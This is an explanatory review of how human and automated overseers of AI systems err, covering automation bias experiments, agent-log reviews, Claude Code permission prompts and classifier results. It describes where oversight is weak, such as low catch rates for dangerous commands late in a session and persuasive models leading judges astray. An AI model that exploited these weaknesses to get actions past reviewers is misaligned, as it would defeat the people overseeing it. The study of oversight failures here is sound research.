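# Bias and error in the overseers of AI systems, and agents designed to limit their impact or their planning horizon

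## Who oversees an AI system, and the two ways an overseer can err

Overseeing an AI system means checking from outside what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Developers, customers, auditors and public authorities all do some of this work, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Overseers also make mistakes, both allowing harmful actions and stopping harmless ones. They come to depend on the companies they inspect, and they may misuse their control. Some researchers therefore study how overseers fail and how to help them, while others design AI agents that would do less damage when the overseer fails.

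An overseer is a person, an institution or a program outside an AI system that can judge, approve, block or correct what the system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate human activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. It counts oversight as effective if harm becomes less likely or less severe. The wider definition includes programs because companies now delegate part of oversight to software, and a program that blocks commands can err in the same two ways as a person.

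### Three arrangements

An overseer can be asked to approve each action before an AI system takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked the user for permission by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that these frequent requests led to approval fatigue, in which people keep approving actions but stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans start with a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, in place of the user.

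In monitoring, the system acts without asking, and the overseer watches and steps in when something looks wrong. The overseer has to notice the problem without being prompted by a request for approval. A driver using a driver-assistance system is in this position. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The case appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

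Users of coding agents tend to move from approving actions towards monitoring them as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this rise as active monitoring, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the rates alone whether people interrupt when it matters.

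An outside audit examines the whole organisation that builds or runs the system. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm. According to EDPS, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, and the External Advisory Group it had set up could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Outsiders therefore lacked either the access or the authority they needed for a useful review.

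These arrangements can be combined. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain the model. A mistake the radiologist misses may still show up some weeks later in the accuracy figures across patients.

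### False approval, false veto and bias

An overseer can err by letting a harmful action or a wrong output through (a false approval), or by blocking or overriding a harmless action or a correct output (a false veto). Psychologists call these errors misses and false alarms. They have long studied them in radiologists and baggage screeners, and analyse them with signal detection theory. The theory separates how well a person can tell whether something is wrong (sensitivity) from how much evidence of trouble the person wants before raising the alarm (the criterion, or threshold).

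A single accuracy score mixes an overseer's sensitivity with its threshold. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separated the two in an experiment with five language models as overseers. Each model had to accept or reject a restaurant recommendation that was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's criteria. The experimenters kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied the accompanying account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. The models rejected at least 99.3% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail, but more detailed accounts led some models to reject more of the correct ones. In the most susceptible model, these false vetoes rose from 58% to 96% of the correct recommendations, while the rates for two frontier models from Anthropic barely changed. The overseer was always shown the review that exposed the flaw,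 so the result doesn't apply to errors that an overseer would have to search for.

A second distinction cuts across this one. Random errors scatter: one reviewer slips on one case, another reviewer on a different one, with no common direction. Bias pushes many judgments the same way. The difference matters because the obvious remedy, asking several people and taking the majority, relies on scatter. Suppose each of three reviewers judges a case correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

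*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.8 this is 0.896, so three reviewers are more accurate than one. At *p* = 0.4 it is 0.352, so the vote is less accurate than a single reviewer.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows the reversal with real judgments. Students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. In blocks where only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. In blocks where 25% were cancerous, the students still leaned towards "non-cancerous", but voting reduced the misses. A shared bias therefore makes voting counterproductive only when the typical reviewer is wrong more often than right on the cases that matter.

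The bias discussed most often in work on AI oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants, which leads to false approvals. EDPS concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever formally makes it. The suspicious models in the restaurant experiment had the opposite tendency.

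### One thousand actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The overseer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the remaining 990. That gives 8 harmful actions caught, 2 false approvals and about 50 false vetoes. A second case lowers the catch rate to 15%, close to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among paid testers, and changes nothing else. The last row of the table adds an overseer who approves everything without reading it.

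| Overseer | Harmful actions caught | False approvals | False vetoes | Share of vetoes that are right | Share of all decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | 8 | 2 | 49.5 | 13.9% | 94.9% |
| Catches 15% | 1.5 | 8.5 | 49.5 | 2.9% | 94.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | none issued | 99.0% |

In the last column, the overseer who reads nothing has the best record of correct decisions, because 99% of the actions were harmless. The careful overseer finds nothing wrong in nearly every inspection. About six out of seven of this overseer's blocks are mistakes, and each one probably draws a complaint. If each check takes a minute, catching one harmful action takes about two hours of reading. The two false approvals may not come to light for months, if at all. An overseer in this position can reasonably come to feel that careful checking is pointless.

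Whether checking is pointless depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Compared with approving everything, the careful overseer prevents 8 harmful actions but makes 49.5 false vetoes. Leaving aside the overseer's time, checking is therefore worthwhile if one harmful action does more than about 6 times the damage of one false veto. At a catch rate of 15%, the ratio has to exceed 33. In some settings it easily does. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), a study of driverless trains, notes that a false alarm might only delay the train. Missing a person on the track is plainly far worse. The organisation that bears the damage and the person who does the checking may therefore disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

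None of this is peculiar to people. If a share *h* of actions is harmful, and an overseer catches a share *c* of them and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, then the share of its vetoes that are right is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*),

which shrinks with *h* however good the overseer is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a case in point. In its pooled test runs 87% of the agents' attempts were failures, and between 97% and 99% of the detector's flags were correct. The paper itself warns that at realistic failure rates most flags would be false alarms. A detector's published precision is worth little until one knows how common failures were in the test.

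In the example, the false veto rate stays at 5% while the catch rate collapses, which describes an overseer who has lost the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A catch rate can also fall because the overseer demands more evidence before blocking. In the textbook signal detection model, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, an overseer with unchanged sensitivity who raised the threshold until the catch rate fell from 80% to 15% would issue well under one false veto per 1,000 actions, so the process would look smooth to the agent.

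People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a higher threshold for reporting a target as the main cause throughout this literature. It also cites earlier studies in which feedback after each trial raised the threshold further, apparently because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. An overseer who catches 80% of harmful actions in a test where they are common should not be expected to catch the same share at work, where they are rarer.

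The arithmetic also works only if someone knows which 10 actions are harmful. Of the 125 agent actions that *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses to test automatic guards, 54 are ambiguous. One is a command that discards code the programmer has not yet saved to a shared server, which may be harmful or exactly what the programmer wanted.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Mathematical work on overseers and safer agents uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal. The *state* is everything about the agent's situation that affects what can happen next. For a coding agent, this includes the contents of the files and the programs now running. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as running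 a command, and it leads to a new state. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

Outcomes are uncertain, so the theory uses *expected value*, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A command that earns 10 points with probability 0.95 and loses 300 with probability 0.05 has an expected value of 9.5 − 15 = −5.5. If doing nothing scores zero, an agent that maximises expected reward should not carry it out, even though the command goes well nineteen times out of twenty.

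*Discounting* settles how much later rewards count. The designer picks a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and the quantity to maximise becomes

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Ten points five steps away count as 5.9 when γ is 0.9 and as 0.3 when γ is 0.5. When γ is zero they count for nothing, and the agent has no reason to prepare for them. The expected discounted total from a given state onwards, under a given policy, is the *value* of that state. It measures how much reward the agent can still expect from where it stands.

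An overseer can veto an AI system's actions or rate its outputs. A veto blocks an action or replaces it with another. Ratings have a more lasting effect because they determine the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. An overseer who mistakenly approves a harmful action at a permission prompt lets that one action through, but mistakenly approving it in a rating rewards that kind of action, and training can then make it more common.

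### Two responses

In the example with a 15% catch rate, 8.5 harmful actions get through. If each does damage *D* on average, the expected damage is 8.5*D*. Raising the catch rate to 80% reduces it to 2*D*. Keeping the catch rate at 15% but building an agent whose harmful actions do, on average, a little under a quarter as much damage would have the same effect.

Improving oversight takes more than asking overseers to pay attention. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant information must reach the overseers, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseers then need the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that still works at that point. Ofqual's advisory group lacked the authority, so it would have failed however perceptive its members were.

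Some designers have worked on the agent instead. They subtract a penalty for side effects from its reward (an impact penalty), limit how hard it optimises, or train it so that it gains nothing by planning for distant consequences. Any of these might help when oversight is poor. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a side effect, which actions are safe enough to choose from, or how good an action looks before its consequences are known, and that person can be wrong too. Each design has to be examined separately to see how far it removes the dependence on a fallible overseer and how far it moves that dependence to an earlier stage.

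The evidence comes from very different kinds of sources. Experiments on people can isolate a cause because the researcher plants the errors and knows where they are, but the participants usually have nothing of their own at risk. Records of working systems cover real stakes but are hard to interpret. Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of permission prompts, for example, is consistent with inattentive users, but also with attentive users of an agent that rarely proposes anything bad. A case report like Ofqual's establishes that a failure can happen, but not how often. Mathematical models can show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether any actual overseer satisfies them. Training experiments can show that a particular error in the feedback changes what a model learns, at least for the models and tasks tested. Simulations allow a researcher to vary things that would be slow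 or dangerous to vary in life, but their results depend on what the researcher built in. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, for instance, uses a formula to represent a reviewer who tires.

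## Experiments on people who check the output of AI systems

Research on people who check machines began in control rooms and cockpits, before language models existed. Much of it goes back to an argument about industrial plants in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

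People are bad at both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them just when the process is behaving strangely.

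A further objection is that operators may not have the judgement to check a computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. The operator can't retrace the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge asks on what basis human judgement can reject the decisions if it wasn't good enough to make them. She concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

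The last step of Bainbridge's argument is not justified, at least outside a control room, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, a reader can confirm that a quotation appears in a book without having known where to look for it. How well people can oversee a more capable system therefore depends on whether its errors are ones they can find with the time and knowledge they have. Bainbridge offers an argument and a few findings from other work, but measuring how often people find errors required experiments in which errors were planted.

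### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could fail, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

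Students without the aid missed an average of 3% of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41%. Skitka calls these errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction although other evidence contradicts it. Students with the aid followed an average of 65% of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. A programmer overseeing an AI agent risks errors of omission by reading only the commands that a classifier has flagged, and errors of commission by accepting the classifier's verdict on a flagged command.

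The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses per 100 events to about 89. It added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would stop improving the overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. People would probably trust such an aid less, so the true threshold may be higher. The calculation also treats every event as equally important. An aid can raise the average score while concentrating the remaining errors in the cases where it fails, and those may be the worst cases.

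### Risk scores in bail decisions

By the late 2010s, researchers were studying machines that made predictions about people. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to predict whether a criminal defendant released before trial would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Some participants also saw the prediction of an algorithm trained on historical records. All had a financial incentive to report their true beliefs.

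Green and Chen found that participants who saw the algorithm's prediction still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Using the algorithm's predictions also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants, an effect Green and Chen call a disparate interaction. An audit of the algorithm alone would not detect this effect, because it arises from how people use the predictions. Participants also err in the same direction, so averaging their predictions would not remove these errors.

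Later experiments by the same pair covered lending as well as bail. In the abstract of a NeurIPS talk on these experiments, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen reports that seeing a risk score also made participants more averse to risk. In signal detection terms, they seem to have lowered their threshold for treating a defendant as dangerous. A score meant only to inform a prediction can thus change how people weigh the possible harms. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) examines the problem in governments, which use such scores in pretrial and sentencing decisions.

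### Questions the checker can't answer alone

Researchers on scalable oversight study how people can check AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple procedures for doing this. They chose questions that most people can't answer unaided, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the language model chose correctly 75% of the time.

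In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They first gave a guess and its probability, then questioned the model freely, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time.

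A little algebra explains how people who caught some of the model's errors could do worse than people who caught none. Suppose the model is wrong with probability *h*. The checker rejects a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. With only two options, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the checker's accuracy is

(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *hc*.

This beats the model's own accuracy, 1 − *h*, only if

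*c*/*f* > (1 − *h*)/*h*.

When the model is right 75% of the time, a checker must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones to improve on its accuracy. Each participant saw exactly one wrong answer, and 72 of the 192 corrected it, so *c* was 37.5%. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they abandoned about 18% of the model's right answers. The ratio was only about 2.1, so they abandoned more right answers (about 100) than they corrected wrong ones (72).

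Even the figure of 72 rescues overstates the checkers' ability to catch errors. In 20 of them, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, contrary to its earlier choice. Recchia and colleagues read the transcripts and found 40 in which participants had got the model to contradict itself or had combined its replies to work out the correct answer. They warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose false answers were consistent with each other, or one that deliberately concealed its errors.

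The required ratio also rises as models improve, from 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time to 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A checker whose skill stays the same will therefore eventually lower the accuracy of the answers. Such a checker may still be worth having where a false veto does less damage than a false approval, but in this experiment both kinds of error resulted in a wrong answer.

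Reading arguments for both answers made people more cautious. Starting from 50% confidence in the model's answer, the average participant who had not read the arguments would have moved to about 83% after the conversation, and the average participant who had read them to about 74%. Those who read the arguments had a final accuracy of 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned statistical tests showed no reliable overall benefit. The most encouraging result in the paper is that they did better than the others when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

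The second experiment ruled out several possible explanations for poor performance. Its 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well on a trial task. They answered 48 questions over several weeks, were paid $17.50 per question, and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw the answer and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

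The lists didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. One likely reason is that the lists were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would steer a non-expert in a useful direction. The experiment is therefore a fair test of these lists, but not of the help a better model might offer. Another ten people answered the questions with web searches and no AI, and they were also right 73% of the time.

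These results contradict a more hopeful finding from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that, on the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy helps less as models learn more, because it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't.

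### Looking for errors in an agent's work

Checking an agent means following a long series of actions, any of which may have gone wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a log of its steps, with screenshots.

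In one task of the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's most common error was estimating the youth ticket price when it couldn't find it, which happened six times. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

For the last study the researchers built a new interface. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, contradicted or unknown, and set out the assumptions the agent had made. Each entry linked to the relevant part of the log. Each participant judged four results with the original display and four with the new one, with two correct and two wrong in each set. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference much too small to support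 any conclusion with 12 participants.

The published averages are detailed enough to recover the number of each kind of judgment:

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong results approved, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Correct results rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong result (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

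Participants caught no more errors with the new interface, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false vetoes. They did find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they approved a wrong result, they were more confident that they had got it right. The confidence interval for this last effect only just excludes zero, so the experiment needs repeating with more people. If the effect is real, it matters because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or look again.

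### Why people accept wrong answers

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, is harder to demonstrate than it sounds. Accepting a machine's answer is a bias only when the available evidence supports a different one. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants' estimated probability that the model's choice was right rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to it. But the model was right 75% of the time, and a sensible person with no knowledge of Lojban would have raised their estimate almost as much. In the flight simulator, the evidence clearly did support a different answer, since the students knew that the gauges were always right.

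The spread of scores in the second experiment is better evidence. The standard deviation of accuracy was 4 percentage points among the freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer, compared with 12 among the ten people who worked without AI. The best two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers seems to have moved everybody's score towards the model's own, raising the scores of weaker participants and lowering those of stronger ones. Ten people is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that reviewers on a panel who have all seen the same machine answer will tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote will correct few of them.

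Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their online research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they could confirm any of the model's claims, even one irrelevant to its conclusion. For example, one of the Lojban questions was which of two translations of an English sentence was better, and GPT-4 suggested checking the meaning of the opening words, which were identical in both. Confirming that detail could make the model look reliable without favouring either translation.

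Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 failed on questions where the material on the web is itself misleading, so honest research would also lead people astray. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who research the same questions with and without having seen the model's answer. The group without AI could in principle provide this comparison, but it is very small. The research still helped somewhat, since participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

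Misplaced trust is the most common explanation, yet people's stated trust predicts their behaviour poorly. The students in the flight simulator thought their aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but still obeyed most of the wrong ones. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a similar gap in professional pilots. During a simulated flight, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they could have checked five other indicators to see whether there was a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one.

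Pilots may not know that they skipped a check. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never been there. If an organisation asks its reviewers whether they verified an output, they may therefore sincerely give a false answer.

In the student experiment, people who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Students who thought the aid often failed made fewer. Skitka's report draws the opposite conclusion from this second correlation, apparently because it interprets a high estimate of failures as high trust. Correlations among 39 students can't establish the cause, but they suggest that it matters whether a person thinks the checking is still their job.

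Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that mental load increases automation bias, but that the bias also occurs when people have only one task. The students with the aid reported trying as hard as those without it and finding the experiment equally difficult, although Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, which seems to imply less effort.

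Checking takes work. Participants in the agent study complained that the logs were repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

### Explanations, warnings and judging first

The results with agents are discouraging for the idea that people will accept fewer wrong answers if they can see how the machine arrived at them. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's work. Participants correctly assessed 39% of the wrong results when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with its own tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

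The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. People who approved wrong results often wrote that the process looked reasonable, or that they would have done it the same way. In many cases they were right about the process, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on the fourth page, and a summary of the plan will hide that mistake. The list of requirements could also hide mistakes, because the researchers drew it up from the agent's own account. If the agent mistakenly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick.

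Explanations can also make overseers too skeptical. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, more detailed accounts of an assistant's checking led some language models to reject more of the correct recommendations. So far no style of explanation has reliably helped people or models separate right outputs from wrong ones.

Warnings have worked better, within limits. Skitka ran a second flight experiment with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told another that they had to. They told a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

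Only the explanation of the two errors made a difference. Students who had heard it obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% for those who knew only that they could verify and 55% for those ordered to verify. The explanation did not reduce errors of omission, which makes sense because the system then gives no instruction for a person to doubt. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second crew member affected either kind of error, even though the experimenters had made both crew members responsible for monitoring.

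The finding about pairs suggests that adding reviewers may not fix oversight. Two people catch more than one only if they look separately. People often put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and this may cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Skitka's co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, as a real colleague might have other duties.

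Holding people accountable or offering them bonuses hasn't helped much either. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check more and make fewer errors, but this may reflect their character more than anything a manager could introduce. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, telling people about a possible £6 bonus changed nothing. When the researchers later offered $15 per correct answer, GPT-4's research lists no longer put people at a disadvantage, but the instructions had changed at the same time, and accuracy stayed at about 75%.

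A popular proposal is that people should commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that they can compare the two and may notice a disagreement. In both of Recchia's main experiments, every participant recorded a probability for each answer before the model gave one, and most still moved towards the model. Since nobody skipped this step, the experiments can't show whether it reduced deference. They do show that it isn't enough when people know little about the subject, because a guess barely better than a coin toss is easy to give up. A radiologist or an experienced programmer has a firmer opinion, so the step may well help them more.

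*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, another 2019 paper by Green and Chen, compared several ways of presenting a risk score and structuring its use, again for bail and lending. The variations influenced participants, but Chen still reported added bias and a changed attitude to risk in a later summary of this line of work.

In the first of Recchia's experiments, arguments for both sides helped people when the model was wrong and did not make them less accurate when it was right. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit with weak language models as judges, but hearing both sides made those judges less accurate when the model under scrutiny was right.

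### Too much reliance and too little

The most comprehensive comparison of people, AI systems and the two together is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse on tasks that involved making a decision, but better on tasks that involved creating content. It usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and beat both when the people were better.

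Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, teams of a person and an AI do worse than the better of the two alone. Such a team can still do much better than the person alone, as in Recchia's first experiment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate the finding by citing it as showing that teams do worse than either member alone, which would mean that AI assistance harms people's performance. The effect also changed over time, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

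Automation bias can't explain the shortfall by itself. If the AI performs better than the person checking it, someone who always accepts its answers will do as well as the AI, so people who do worse must be rejecting good advice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, concludes that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI. It cites a 2024 preprint on medical imaging by Gaube and colleagues, which found that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. People often accept wrong outputs and reject good ones because they can't tell which is which.

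A warning that makes people more suspicious in general will reduce false approvals but increase false vetoes, and may leave accuracy unchanged. Suspicion helped Skitka's students because they had reliable gauges to consult, but someone assessing a legal argument without legal training has nothing comparable to check. It would be more useful to give people independent evidence about the particular output, such as a second source or a test of the program.

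### What short tasks cannot show

Errors may be much more common in these experiments than in routine oversight. Half of the results in the last agent study were wrong, as were a quarter of the model's answers in Recchia's experiments. Rarer errors are easier to miss, so people probably catch a smaller share of them in routine oversight than in the laboratory. Bainbridge warned that if the failure rate were increased on purpose to keep operators alert, they would stop trusting the system.

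The participants also differ from real overseers in some respects. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that crowd workers don't represent experts and that, unlike judges, they make predictions rather than decisions. Their predictions don't affect whether anyone goes to prison. The same paper argues that such studies can still reveal general tendencies. The engine shutdowns by professional pilots support this, since expertise evidently doesn't eliminate automation bias. But experiments on non-experts can't show how much expertise reduces the bias, and the studies of language models described here didn't test lawyers or surgeons on questions from their own fields.

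An hour in a laboratory is also too short for habits to form. Somebody who works with the same system for a year might learn where it tends to fail and check it more efficiently, or might stop checking after months without an incident. Several participants in the first agent study said that with more time they could learn what the system was capable of and focus their checks accordingly. A participant in the last study, which recruited different people, noticed that they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

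Recchia's participants dealt with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the last agent study used GPT-5. Newer systems have since overtaken all three. They make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. None of the experiments with language models used a system that was trying to get a bad action past its reviewer. Khan and colleagues provided some indirect evidence on persuasive systems in 2024, when they had models argue for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result.

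Finally, an experimenter has to define an error before measuring how often people miss one, and this was difficult in the agent study. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to calculate the saving in different ways. One of them also asked the agent for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, received five of the six, and considered that good enough. Scoring this as a false approval would mean judging the agent by the wording of the request rather than by the user's own standard, which was whether the result met their need.

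## Oversight in working systems: what the records show and what the law assumes

The records of a working system usually show only what people approved or blocked, and someone has to work out afterwards which decisions were mistakes.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, but Anthropic thinks many approve by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. The contrast suggests that people read the plans, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, so the 39% may have little to do with caution.

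The 97% also excludes commands for which users have turned prompts off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. The people who still answer prompts may therefore be more cautious than the average user, or simply newer.

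To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that this was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, since only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full table:

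| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch, so using both checks would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

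Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline. But unless the dangerous command was timed at random, the decline may partly reflect differences between testers, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The testers also had no code of their own at risk. A developer would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete a week's work, although people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. The 13.6% rate is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary users, but even if their rate were three times as high, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

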